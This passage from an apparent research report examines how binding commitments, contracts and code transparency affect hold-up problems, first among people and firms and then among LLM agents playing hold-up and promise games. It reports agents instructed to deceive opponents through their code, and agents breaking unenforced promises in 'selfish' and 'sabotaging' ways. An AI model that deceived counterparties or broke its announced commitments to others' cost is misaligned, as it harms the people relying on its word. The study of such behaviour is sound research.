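*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers what happens if each party's decision is a program that the other can read. In its example, two programmers decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each would rather keep their own space closed while using the other's. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and end up worse off than if both had opened their space.

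In Tennenholtz's version, each programmer submits a program that can read the other's program as text. One possible program shares the disk space if the other program is identical to it, and refuses otherwise. If both programmers submit this program, both share. If one submits a different program, the other's program refuses, and the one who switched does no better than if both had refused. Neither can gain by switching, even though they interact only once, so the pair of programs is a "program equilibrium".

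Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. In the gateway example, B can always secure 0 for itself and hold A to 0 by not adapting, so any fee from 0 to 14 is possible. B's program reads A's program and adapts only if it finds the agreed fee there, so a program that charges 21 earns A nothing. But the result doesn't favour any particular fee, and a fee of 14, which leaves B with nothing, is as stable as a fee of 10.

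This works only if the parties agree on a programming language, can read each other's programs, and know that the computer will run the programs they read. Every program must also reach a decision. Tennenholtz ensures this by using programs without loops, while *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows a default, such as treating a program that never stops as a refusal. Tennenholtz also assumes that the players carry out whatever their programs select. If A's principal can still change the gateway's settings by hand, a program that selects a fee of 10 does not guarantee that fee.

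Requiring identical text is also fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, a program written in C++ and one written in Python will refuse each other. Later researchers therefore designed programs that respond to what the other program does.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the permitted proof is long enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other.

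Other programs simulate their opponent to decide what to do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) covers programs that cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise run the simulation. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is one in ten, the chain of simulations lasts ten steps on average. Simulation can handle programs that are hard to interpret, but it relies on the opponent behaving the same in simulation as in the real encounter.

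All of these schemes suit language-model agents poorly, because an agent's owner will rarely show anyone its full workings. Duclaux and colleagues call full access to the other program a strong assumption. More often, one party can only send the other test questions, or knows only that both use the same family of models. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, cooperation became easier to sustain as the programs had more information about each other. With no information, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

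But a language model can read the code that sets the gateway's fee. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

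That accuracy would be enough in the gateway example. Suppose B adapts only when it judges A's code to be honest, and is right with probability r. Honest code then earns A 10r on average, and code that charges 21 earns it 21(1 − r), so A prefers honest code if r is above 21/31, about 68%. But the accuracy was measured on strategies from a public library, and nobody had written them to mislead a reader. In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to deceive their opponents through their code, and they did not do much better than those opponents. That is mildly reassuring, though all the agents ran on the same model, Kimi K2.

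### The costs of being bound

A penalty binds A only if A can't buy its way out. Suppose A would owe its penalty of 22 to a marketplace operator, who collects nothing if A keeps its promise. A can offer the operator 1 to cancel the penalty and say that otherwise it will keep its promise. The operator does better by accepting, and A then charges 21 and nets 20. Schelling described the same weakness using a house buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can pay the third party a small sum to call off the bet.

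He suggested making such bets with many people, so that it would be too hard to bring them all into the negotiation. An institution whose business depended on never renegotiating would also solve the problem. Alternatively, A could owe the penalty to B. B wouldn't accept 1 to cancel it, because B loses 11 from a breach. But under this arrangement, B would profit whenever it could make an honest A look guilty.

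A commitment that nobody can cancel can waste resources when circumstances change. Suppose the cost of serving B unexpectedly rises from 0 to 30, while access is still worth 22 to B. Serving B now wastes 8. If A must pay 22 for refusing, it will serve B anyway, because serving B loses it only 20. The parties could avoid the waste if A paid B between 12 and 20 to release it, but they can't do this if the code has no provision for release. The option to renegotiate can therefore prevent waste, but it can also weaken a promise, and the parties have to decide whether to include it before they know which situation they will face.

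Being able to make binding promises also exposes A to extortion. C could threaten to flood the gateway with traffic unless A promises it free access for a year. The threat can work if A can bind itself. Otherwise the promise is worth little to C, because A can drop it as soon as the danger has passed. Schelling gave the secret ballot as an example of an inability that protects people. Voters can't prove how they voted, so they can't sell their votes, but nobody can force them to vote a certain way either.

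The same devices make A's threats believable. Suppose B also buys data from a rival gateway, and A threatens to cut B off unless B stops. Carrying out the threat would cost A its fee of 10, so B can ignore it unless A has code in place that automatically cancels B's key if B deals with the rival. Schelling defined a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would prefer not to do when the time comes, so threats need commitment as promises do.

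If both sides can commit, they may commit to incompatible terms. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, with each offer binding as soon as its author signs it. Both may sign before either letter arrives. Software agents could lock themselves into conflicting terms this way within seconds. If A's principal locks the fee at 14 while B's principal forbids B from paying more than 9, B never adapts, and the two lose the whole surplus of 14.

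## Evidence from people and firms that controlled a shared facility

People in B's position often invest even when nothing binds A, although in theory B would not adapt its system without that protection. People in A's position often treat them decently. Whether AI agents would do the same depends on why people do. Software may have nothing like a dislike of cheating, but courts and customers who remember how they were treated can still have an effect if someone identifiable is responsible for the agent.

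### A gate on a one-lane road

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published an experiment in which two players, Acme and Bolt, each ran a trucking company. On each of 20 trips, a player earned 60 cents minus 1 cent for every second on the road. The trucks travelled in opposite directions, and their short routes shared a one-lane stretch. Each player also had a longer road to itself, but lost at least 10 cents on any trip that used it. The best plan was to take turns on the short route.

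Some pairs had no gates. In others, only Acme could close a gate on the one-lane stretch to keep Bolt out, and in a third group both players had a gate. Over the 20 trips, pairs without gates made a joint profit of about $2.03, pairs with one gate lost $4.06 between them, and pairs with two gates lost $8.75. Bolt lost $2.87 when only Acme had a gate and $4.69 when both did, so Bolt did worse when it had a gate too. *The Face of Bargaining*, on the same line of research, reports the same ranking and that only pairs without threats maximised their payoffs.

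B might therefore be unwise to protect itself by acquiring a way to hurt A in return. How far this applies to software depends on why the pairs lost money. Deutsch and Krauss thought that people resist a threat to save face, and an agent without pride might take turns instead. But the players also lost money while each waited for the other to back down, and two programs that each expect the other to yield would also waste time. The players' money was imaginary, and in 1966 the psychologist Philip Gallo reported much more cooperation when players in a similar game could win real money.

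### What a contract does to people

The players in the trucking game had no agreement to break, but Hoppe and Schmitz gave some of their 960 participants a contract. Their laboratory experiment introduced the second hold-up game, in which the seller can spend 8 to adapt a unit for one buyer. Each pair played once, for euros. The table uses the counts that Yao and colleagues took from Hoppe and Schmitz's manuscript, and it treats pairs that refused to sign as pairs that did not invest.

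| Contract | Pairs that invested | Share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 53 | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | 15 of 64 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | 50 of 55 | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | 43 of 64 | 67.2% | 0% |

The ordinary option worked almost as well as theory predicts. The fixed price did worse than no contract at all, so a badly chosen contract can discourage investment that people would have risked without one.

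The renegotiable option is harder to explain. Sellers invested 26 percentage points more often with it than with no contract, though in theory it should have done no better. If buyers dislike leaving sellers with a loss, some sellers will invest even without a contract. But the buyer has the same freedom to set the price in both games, so fairness alone should produce the same investment rate in each.

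Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract served as a reference point, an idea Hart and Moore proposed in 2008. On this view, a contract sets what each side feels entitled to, even where it doesn't determine what happens. Without a contract, a seller offered 5 for an adapted unit sees the buyer as stingy. With an option at 15, the same seller feels it has lost 10 that it was owed, and may refuse the offer out of anger even though refusing costs it 5. A buyer who expects that reaction, or who also feels that 15 is the proper price, pays more.

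They wrote only that the finding "might be attributed" to reference points. Later experiments give the idea mixed support. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, found that the effect survived when the parties could make informal agreements and revise the terms later. Erlei and Reinhold followed up earlier work by the same three economists and found a substantially different pattern of "shading", in which a disappointed party retaliates by performing grudgingly. Whether buyers chose the type of contract or had it assigned to them also mattered.

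If this reading is right, the parties' feelings about the contract provided the protection, because its terms let the buyer ignore the price. A fee of 10 that A can revise at will would help B only if A treats it as an obligation or expects B to turn down a profitable deal out of resentment. An agent that weighs only the money will do neither. The ordinary option works without such feelings, so the 90.9% figure is more useful for designing terms for agents.

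### Promises and threats

*Promises, Threats and Fairness* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) reports an experiment in which players had no contract but could communicate. A seller could spend 60 Swedish kronor, then a little over $7, to create 100 kronor. The buyer then proposed how to split the 100. If the seller rejected the split, both got nothing and the seller still lost the 60. The players were business and economics students in Stockholm who played once and never learned who their partner was. If players are selfish, theory again predicts no investment.

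| | No messages | Seller could write | Buyer could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the seller (kronor) | 48.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Average profit of sellers who invested (kronor) | −12.9 | −6.4 | +8.8 |

Messages from sellers raised investment significantly. The rise with messages from buyers could be chance, but only those messages made investing profitable on average.

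Buyers mostly wrote promises, and ten of the sixteen investments in that group followed an explicit promise. Seven of the ten buyers had promised 80 kronor, which splits the net gain of 40 evenly, and three had promised 70. All ten kept their word. Nine sellers wrote threats to reject anything below a stated amount. Five buyers offered less, and only one of the five sellers carried out the threat. One seller who had demanded 80 accepted 30.

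Reputation can't explain why people kept their promises, since nobody could recognise anyone afterwards. Ellingsen and Johannesson explain it with two motives, a dislike of breaking one's word and a dislike of unequal outcomes. In their model, a buyer loses l units of satisfaction by breaking a promise and b units for each krona by which the buyer ends up ahead of the seller. If x is the least the seller would accept, the buyer can credibly promise up to x + l/(1 − 2b), but never more than the even split of 80.

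Suppose x is 33 and l is only 5. A buyer who doesn't mind being ahead (b = 0) can credibly promise 38, which doesn't cover the seller's 60. A buyer with b = 0.45 can promise the full 80, because that buyer values the extra money from cheating so little that a mild dislike of lying outweighs it. Hating to be behind weakens a seller's threats, because each extra krona is worth more to that seller, which makes a poor offer hard to reject even after swearing to. With the same l, and a seller who loses 1 in satisfaction for each krona of disadvantage, a threat raises the lowest offer the seller will accept only from 33 to 35.

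For a controller with neither motive, l and b are both zero, and its promise adds nothing to x. If the access seeker also cares only about money, x falls to almost zero, which is the textbook result. The evidence on the other side is thin, since ten kept promises are compatible with a true cheating rate as high as a quarter.

It is also unclear whether promising made people honest or honest people were more likely to promise. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tested whether people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations. He concluded that expectations could not explain the effect and that people seem to prefer keeping promises for its own sake. In one treatment of a 2016 experiment by Ismayilov and Potters, the message never reached the other player, but people who had written a promise still behaved better than those who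 hadn't. Ismayilov and Potters suspected that trustworthy people are more inclined to make promises. If so, a promise is useful as information about its author, and an agent provides no such information when its operator gives every copy the same reassuring text.

### Neutral judges, punishment and reputation

*Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation* (Yang, 2021) surveys 26 laboratory studies of hold-up published between 1993 and 2020. All of them found some underinvestment, but less than selfish players would produce. Nearly all the players were business or economics students. Several studies tested remedies that theory recommends.

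Gerald Eisenkopf and Stephan Nüesch had a third party divide the proceeds in place of the player who had not invested. Investment rose when a computer picked the third party at random and the third party earned a fixed fee. The benefit shrank when the non-investing player picked the third party, who earned more the more often they were picked. When candidates could also message that player or build a reputation with them, the benefit disappeared and investment fell below the level with no third party. This result probably carries over to agents better than most, because it depends on who pays the judge. For example, a firm that holds an agent's bond and depends on that agent for business is a poor judge of whether the agent broke its promise.

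Punishment also helped. In a 2013 study by Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues, every player who could exploit an investor did so when the investor couldn't respond. When the investor could destroy most of the exploiter's gain by giving up all of its own, only half did. But this works only if the investor is, or seems, angry enough to accept that loss for revenge. An agent told to maximise profit has no reason to punish a controller it will not meet again, and a controller that knows about the instruction can ignore the threat.

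In a 2012 study by Steffen Huck and colleagues, reputation raised investment only part of the way to the efficient level, even when investors could see how a particular partner had behaved. Investment reached the efficient level when investors could also choose among partners. Both conditions require partners to keep the same identity from one deal to the next.

Ernst Fehr and colleagues found a result that conflicts with Grossman and Hart's account of ownership. They let pairs decide whether one player or both should own the project. Most chose joint ownership, and most joint owners invested efficiently, although theory predicts that each would invest too little and rely on the other's effort. Yang attributes this partly to fairness, and warns that it may not hold with more partners or a stronger temptation to free-ride.

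### Coal contracts and the power plant next door

Firms deal in larger sums than students, over longer periods, and they use lawyers. In 1987 the economist Paul Joskow published a study of nearly 300 contracts in force in 1979 between American coal suppliers and electric utilities. He examined whether the parties signed longer contracts when they depended more on each other.

The clearest case is a "mine-mouth" power plant, built beside the mine that feeds it, where neither the plant nor the mine has a convenient alternative to the other. Joskow found that contracts for such plants ran more than a decade longer than other coal contracts, after allowing for quantity and region. Contracts were also longer for larger annual deliveries and for coal from the western states, where mines are few and large and a utility has fewer alternatives than in the East.

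This fits the theory, because the firms with the most to fear from later bargaining did the most to avoid it. It doesn't by itself show that the long contracts worked. When market prices for coal fell in the 1980s, utilities had a reason to escape expensive contracts, but Joskow found in a 1990 follow-up that suppliers generally held them to the agreed terms. Those suppliers could go to court, and the utilities that had signed still existed. An agent that its operator may replace next year can't make a 20-year commitment of its own, though its principal can. The coal study is therefore evidence about how principals might protect themselves, but it doesn't show how their agents would behave under the contract.

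### The dispute over Fisher Body

The dispute between General Motors and Fisher Body is the most famous example of hold-up between firms, though it may not have been hold-up at all. In 1919 GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. Exclusivity protected Fisher's investment in equipment for GM's models, and the price formula protected GM. According to Klein, Crawford and Alchian, demand for closed cars then grew much faster than either side had expected, which made the formula very favourable to Fisher. Fisher also refused to put its plants next to GM's assembly lines. GM ended the problem by buying the rest of the company in 1926.

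Ronald Coase, whose work on why firms exist had started this line of research, rejected the hold-up story in a 2000 article. GM had owned 60% of Fisher's shares since 1919, so Fisher's other owners would have been exploiting the company's majority shareholder. Fisher had also built plants close to GM's, and the Fisher brothers held senior positions at GM before the merger. Coase thought GM had bought the remaining shares to bring the brothers fully into its management. Klein maintained that hold-up had taken place but later based more of his case on a dispute over a new body plant in Flint, Michigan.

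Coase's argument about plant locations and ownership is more convincing, so the case is poor evidence that hold-up drives mergers. It still shows how hard opportunism can be to identify. The two sides had a written contract, corporate minutes and sworn testimony, yet disagreed about whether anyone had behaved opportunistically. A gateway's logs would settle where and when A refused a request, but a dispute over A's reasons could be just as hard to resolve.

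### Irrigators and fishers

Courts play a smaller part in the cases that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She compared communities that had shared water, fish, forests or pasture for generations with others that had ruined theirs. Farmers who share a canal draw on a common supply, but those upstream also control how much reaches the others because they can take water first.

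In the irrigated land around Valencia in Spain, farmers draw water in turn. The next farmer in line waits at the canal and sees whether the previous one stops on time, so monitoring takes almost no effort. The farmers also employ guards, and a court of elected irrigators meets every Thursday outside the cathedral to hear complaints. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved one spot along every day. Anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher entitled to it.

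Ostrom found that the lasting systems generally had monitors who were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repetition and seriousness. Small first fines are hard to explain if users comply only when the penalty outweighs the gain from breaking a rule. In the gateway example, a penalty below 11 leaves A better off breaking its word. Ostrom argued that most users are willing to comply as long as others do. A small fine reminds someone who slipped or had a bad year, and it shows everyone else that the monitors are watching. She tested part of this in the laboratory with James Walker and Roy Gardner in 1992. Groups that could fine each other but not talk gained little after the cost of fining. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned close to the maximum.

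Case studies can't show that the rules caused the success, because communities that manage to agree on fines may differ in other ways from those that don't. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found that they largely supported Ostrom's principles, which eases the worry that she had picked cases that fit them.

Monitoring by the next user in line transfers easily to agents, because it relies on that user's interest in getting a turn. Graduated penalties work poorly on an agent that cares only about money and can change its name. Suppose the first fine is 2 and the second is 30. An agent with one lasting identity gains 9 from its first breach and then has good reason to stop, but an agent that can get a new identifier for less than 9 can breach every month and pay only the first-time fine.

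## The hold-up game played by AI agents

In laboratory experiments, people invested much more often under a renegotiable option contract than under no contract, although in theory the two protect an investment equally badly. If anger at losing an agreed price explains this difference, the difference should disappear between agents that weigh only the money. Yao and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They kept Hoppe and Schmitz's adaptation cost of 8, unit values of 10 and 22, and contract price of 15, but expressed them in thousands of dollars.

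### Five contracts and 1,440 games

Each agent's prompt named the firm it acted for, told it to maximise that firm's profit, and set out the full rules, including what each side would earn from every outcome. It also described the deal as the only time the parties would ever meet. Each agent saw the other's moves, but not its reasons or which model it was.

The 96 scenarios cover 32 lines of business with three sites each. In one scenario, a supplier can fit a seawater treatment unit to collars built into an aquarium's tank walls. Half the scenarios use the original amounts and half use amounts three times as large. Yao and colleagues wrote every prompt in two versions to check whether the results depended on phrasing.

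Three pairings played each scenario once under each contract, for 288 games per contract: Opus selling to Sol, Sol selling to Opus, and Sol on both sides. Four of the contracts come from Hoppe and Schmitz. The fifth condition has no contract, but the prompt describes 15 as a commonly quoted price that binds nobody. This condition tests whether mentioning a price is enough to change behaviour.

The table gives the share of pairs in which the seller adapted the unit.

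| Contract | Theory | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.5% | 0% (0 of 288) |
| Reference price of 15, not binding | 0% | not tested | 0% (0 of 288) |
| Fixed price of 15 | 0% | 23.4% | 0% (0 of 288) |
| Option at 15 | 100% | 90.9% | 100% (288 of 288) |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | 0% | 67.2% | 0% (0 of 288) |

The agents did what theory predicts. Under the fixed price, every seller signed and every buyer refused. Under the renegotiable option, both parties signed all 288 times, and the buyer then let the option lapse and named its own price. One Opus seller explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

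The buyers had expected this when they signed. They put the chance that the seller would adapt at 99% on average under the ordinary option and at 5% or less under every other contract. Under contracts that let them name a price, they nearly always offered 0 or 1 for the unadapted unit, and the sellers accepted. The buyer and seller then earned a total of 10, compared with the 14 they would have earned from an adapted unit.

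The agents were slightly more reliable than people under the contract that works, but much less willing to invest under the others. A firm that keeps a renegotiable contract when agents replace people on both sides could therefore lose the investment altogether.

Because the results were so uniform, the 1,440 games also provide less information than a sample of that size normally would. The scenarios are 96 versions of one game, and neither the phrasing nor tripling the amounts changed any investment decision. The experiment is strong evidence about how these two models play this game, but it can't show how other models would.

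### What buyers would have paid

No seller adapted under the renegotiable option, so there was no evidence from the games of how a buyer would treat a seller who did. Yao and colleagues therefore gave fresh buyer agents the usual prompt, told each one whether the seller had adapted the unit, and asked for its decision. They collected 768 decisions, using both models as buyers, for both the renegotiable option and the game with no contract.

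No buyer offered more than 1, even for an adapted unit worth 22, or 66 in the tripled scenarios, and none used its option to buy at the contract price. If sellers had adapted and accepted these offers, they would have recovered almost none of the 8 they spent. In Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiment, human buyers offered sellers almost half of the proceeds, even without messages.

No seller ever spent the 8 and then received an offer of 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether these agents would have accepted it. Buyers acted as if they would. A seller's principal could try to change that expectation by instructing its agent to refuse less than 15 for an adapted unit and showing the buyer the instruction. If the buyer believed the instruction, it would pay 15, because it would earn 7 by doing so and nothing by offering less. Yao and colleagues did not test such instructions.

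### Without the instruction to maximise profit

The agents might have played this way only because their prompts told them to maximise profit. To check, Yao and colleagues ran another 1,152 games, half with that instruction and half without it. These games covered the two mixed-model pairings and three of the contracts: none, the option and the renegotiable option. They also dropped a question from the main experiment that asked sellers what revenue they expected with and without adapting, because answering it could have pushed sellers toward that calculation.

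The instruction didn't change investment. With or without it, every seller adapted under the ordinary option and none did under the other two contracts. Buyers again offered 0 or 1 when Yao and colleagues asked them about adapted units.

This rules out a single sentence as the cause of the results, but it is a mild test. The agents still handled sales or procurement for a named firm, the rules still listed what each side would earn, and the agents had no other goal. An agent told to treat suppliers fairly, or to protect its firm's reputation, might pay more than 1.

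### Changing the numbers

The hold-up problem is a textbook example that probably appears in both models' training data. The models could have reproduced the standard answer, that options protect investment and investment fails without them, without working it out. Yao and colleagues tested for this by choosing new numbers that made the standard answer wrong.

Under the ordinary option, adapting is the right decision only if the option price covers the cost of adapting and is too high for an unadapted unit. The original numbers meet both conditions, since the price of 15 exceeds both the cost of 8 and the unadapted unit's value of 10, so a seller that checked only one could still decide correctly. The table shows two new sets of numbers, each of which fails one condition.

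| | Cost of adapting | Value unadapted | Option price | Value adapted | Seller earns if it adapts | Seller earns if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 8 | 10 | 15 | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| Low option price | 8 | 14 | 10 | 42 | 2 | 10 |
| High cost | 30 | 17 | 21 | 63 | −9 | 0 |

At the low option price, the buyer purchases the unit even if the seller has not adapted it. A seller that checked only whether the price covers the cost would still adapt it. Both parties signed all 48 contracts of this kind, and no seller adapted the unit, so neither model was following that rule.

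When the cost of adapting is high, a seller that adapts wins the sale but loses money. A seller that checked only whether the price was too high for an unadapted unit would still adapt. These games tested for that rule much less well than intended, because a contract earns both sides nothing if nobody adapts, so there is no point in signing it. Every Sol seller declined to sign, as did some of the buyers. Only 9 of the 48 games reached the seller's decision, all with Opus as the seller. Opus did not adapt in any of them, but whether Sol follows the rule remains untested.

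The whole study had 384 games, including fixed-price contracts and options with ordinary prices for comparison, and every decision was consistent with theory. Buyers signed a fixed-price contract whenever the price was below the value of an unadapted unit and refused it otherwise. A buyer that assumes the worst about the seller would do the same, so the fixed-price games can't show whether buyers reasoned about the seller's incentives.

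More importantly, Yao and colleagues couldn't reverse the answer for the renegotiable option, because no contract price makes adapting worthwhile when the buyer can ignore it. The finding that is most surprising given the human results is therefore also the one where it is hardest to rule out that the models recalled the answer. The two models' success with unfamiliar numbers under the ordinary option makes recall less likely, but still possible.

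### When the investor names the price

In another set of games, a buyer agent invests in its own site and the seller is a simple pricing program. This setup is closer to the gateway example, where B adapts its own system and A charges for access.

In one scenario, a film studio wants a motion-capture service and can first install docks for one supplier's equipment. The service is worth 80 to the studio without docks and 167.5 with the best installation, which costs 30. If the studio's agent names the price, the supplier's program accepts anything from 0.5 upward, so the studio can keep 137 after costs. If the program names the price, it charges the service's full value less 0.5, so the studio cannot recover its spending on docks. The agent should then install nothing, and the deal creates a net value of 80 instead of 137.5.

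Opus and Sol made 768 investment decisions, and the program named the price in half of them. Both models chose the best level of investment every time, which was nothing when the program named the price. When they named it themselves, they always offered a price of 0.5. Explaining how the program would react made no difference, since they had already worked it out.

Two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, also nearly always refused to invest when the program set the price, but they did poorly when they set it themselves. The best attainable payoff averages 137 across the scenarios. When the models set the price, Luna fell short of that by 88.9 on average and Haiku by 31.8, mostly because they offered far more than the program would have accepted. Telling them what the program would accept reduced the shortfalls to 37.2 for Luna and 5.1 for Haiku.

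Much of the overpayment therefore came from misjudging the other side, though Luna kept overpaying after it was told the lowest acceptable price. A firm that deals with a weaker model may get better terms than theory predicts, but it could lose them when the other side upgrades its model or improves its prompt.

These games did not include the contract that would help B most, an option to buy access at a fixed fee. Renegotiable options failed in the five-contract games, but in those games one party's investment benefited the other, so that result is no evidence that a fixed-fee option would not work for B.

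### How far the result reaches

The agents had no reputations or future dealings to protect. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that renegotiable contracts might become useful again when agents do. A buyer that needs the same seller next month has a reason to pay 15 that no buyer in these games had.

The agents also knew every payoff. A real supplier would have to estimate what an adaptation is worth to its customer, who has a reason to understate it. Under the ordinary option, the supplier would also have to judge whether the customer would buy at the agreed price. A mistake in either judgment could lead an agent to invest when it shouldn't, or to refuse a contract that would have protected it.

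Under the ordinary option, the rules of the game made a later sale impossible, so the agents never had the chance to break their agreement not to renegotiate. The 288 successes show that the agents relied on a ban that the rules enforced. Yao and colleagues recommend that firms use options that exclude renegotiation, but only when the parties can commit to that exclusion.

Sol and Opus are a narrow sample. In the games between two agents, Opus never played against itself, and an Opus buyer might treat an Opus seller differently, although neither agent knew which model it was facing. Other models may differ more. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner and Krzus) collected 158,388 decisions from five leading models that advised on "efficient breach", which means breaking a contract because paying damages costs less than performing it. On identical cases, the models' rates of recommending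 a breach differed by as much as 96 percentage points. A game with fixed payoffs leaves less room for opinion than legal advice does, but the spread is a reason not to treat two models as typical.

The human figures come from a different experiment, in which people played for euros through another interface, so the exact gap between 67.2% and zero means little. But people also invested in 41.5% of pairs with no contract, where the agents never invested, and a different interface is unlikely to explain differences that large.

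Yao and colleagues collected their data in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat the work. In a related paper, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues test models on contracts written in ordinary language, but they list renegotiation among the subjects they have yet to cover.

### Do agents stay this close to theory elsewhere?

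Earlier experiments suggest that models move toward textbook behaviour as they reason more. In a 2025 study by Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Xianghua Wu, one model offered another a contract, and the second decided how much costly effort to make. According to Yao and colleagues, the models offering contracts chose enforceable incentives where people often promised a bonus and relied on trust. Models that reason before answering relied on enforceable terms even more. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) also reports that more deliberation moved play in that study closer to the theoretical prediction.

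Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found a difference between two older models similar to the one between Yao and colleagues' large and small models. In standard economic games, GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded weakly to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. However, the two studies used different games, and nobody has run the same hold-up game across several generations of models.

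The pattern weakens when the game gets harder. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over the quantity and price of a supply contract, in 9,840 negotiations. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The buyer and seller take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and in most experiments each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth. The best strategy requires each side to work out what the other's offers reveal. The prompts gave the agents the facts of the game but not this strategy.

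In the 2,160 main negotiations, in which each model faced a copy of itself, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available gain before the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, where theory predicts 1.25, and after the cost of delay they kept about 66% of the gain, compared with 96% for ideal players. Sellers who moved first typically proposed a quantity of about 60, halfway between the averages for high and low demand. In theory, they should offer terms that lead the buyer to reveal whether demand is high or low.

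Some models also accepted contracts that lost money, despite instructions to reject them. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations for the weakest group of models, 0.6% for the middle group and never for the strongest. Nearly all the cases came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine models that don't reason before answering. An access seeker represented by a weak model could therefore lose money even if everyone keeps their promises.

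The agents also divided the gain more evenly than theory predicts. When the seller could wait and the buyer couldn't, the buyer should have received about 13% of the gain but got 40.2%. With the positions reversed, the buyer should have received 91% but got 70.9%. All nine models showed this pattern. But among the three strongest models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which did best against the others, also had results furthest from the theoretical split, because it took more than theory predicts.

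Liang and Xu used older models than Yao and colleagues, and none from Anthropic, so newer models might come closer to what theory predicts in the harder game too. More reasoning alone may not be enough, since GPT-5.2 reached agreement sooner when Liang and Xu let it reason for longer, but divided the gain in much the same way.

In the gateway example, a tendency to settle near the middle could decide whether B adapts. B recovers the 8 it spends only if it keeps more than 36% of the 22 that access is worth. It would gain about 0.8 with a 40.2% share and lose about 5 with a 13% share. But the buyers in Liang and Xu's games had no sunk investment and could respond to a poor offer with a counteroffer. B can't do that if the controller names a final fee, and in Yao and colleagues' games the side that named the price took nearly everything.

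## Experiments on promises that nothing enforces

The buyers who ignored the contract price in Yao and colleagues' games broke no promise, because the renegotiable option let them name their own price. In other experiments, an agent announces what it will do, or the researcher announces it on the agent's behalf, and the agent is then free to do otherwise. Breaking the promise carries no penalty beyond any loss in the game itself.

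### Nine models and six games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models this way: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen3. The models played six standard games in groups of three to five. In three of the games, each player chooses between two actions, such as whether to volunteer for a task that somebody must do. In the other three, each player picks a number from 0 to 5, such as how many tokens to put into a shared pool.

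Each model played against a written description of the other players. The prompt gave the rules, told the model to maximise its payout, and stated what it and the others had publicly announced. The model then chose its real action. Shi and colleagues ran 756 scenarios per model, repeated each one five times, and used the most common answer as the model's decision. They calculated who gained and who lost by assuming that everyone else did as announced.

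In the three-player fishing game, each player may catch up to 5 fish. If the total exceeds 9, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. In one scenario, the agent has announced a catch of 2 and the other two players have announced 4 each. If all three keep their word, the total is 10 and everyone earns 0. If the agent catches 1 instead, the lake survives, the agent earns 1 and the others earn 4 each. Shi and colleagues call this a "win-win" deviation. If the agent catches 0, it earns nothing but the others still earn 4 each, which they call "altruistic". If it catches 3 or more, the lake still collapses.

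If the others had announced 3 and 4, an agent that kept its promise to catch 2 would bring the total to exactly nine. Catching 3 would destroy the lake and lose the agent its own 2 fish, which makes it a "sabotaging" deviation. A "selfish" deviation is easier to see in the shared-pool game, because a fisher can't profit from a collapse. Players in that game start with five tokens each. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally, so with three players, each token contributed returns half a token to the contributor. Compared with keeping its promise, an agent that announced 5 and contributes 0 gains 2.5, and each of the others loses 2.5.

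| Deviation | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often agents took the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No better | 19.3% |

The last column covers only scenarios in which such a deviation was possible, and one scenario can allow several kinds, so the percentages don't add up to 100. Agents took a profitable deviation about half as often when it hurt the group.

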